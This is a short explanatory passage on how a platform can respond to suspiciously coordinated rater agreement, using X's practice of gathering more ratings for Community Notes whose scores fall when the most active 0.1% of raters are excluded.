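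A developer can also respond to suspicious agreement among raters by collecting more ratings instead of discarding the ones it has. X does this for Community Notes whose scores fall too far when it leaves out the most active 0.1% of raters. If the raters who agree are honest, their ratings still count, but the result is delayed.
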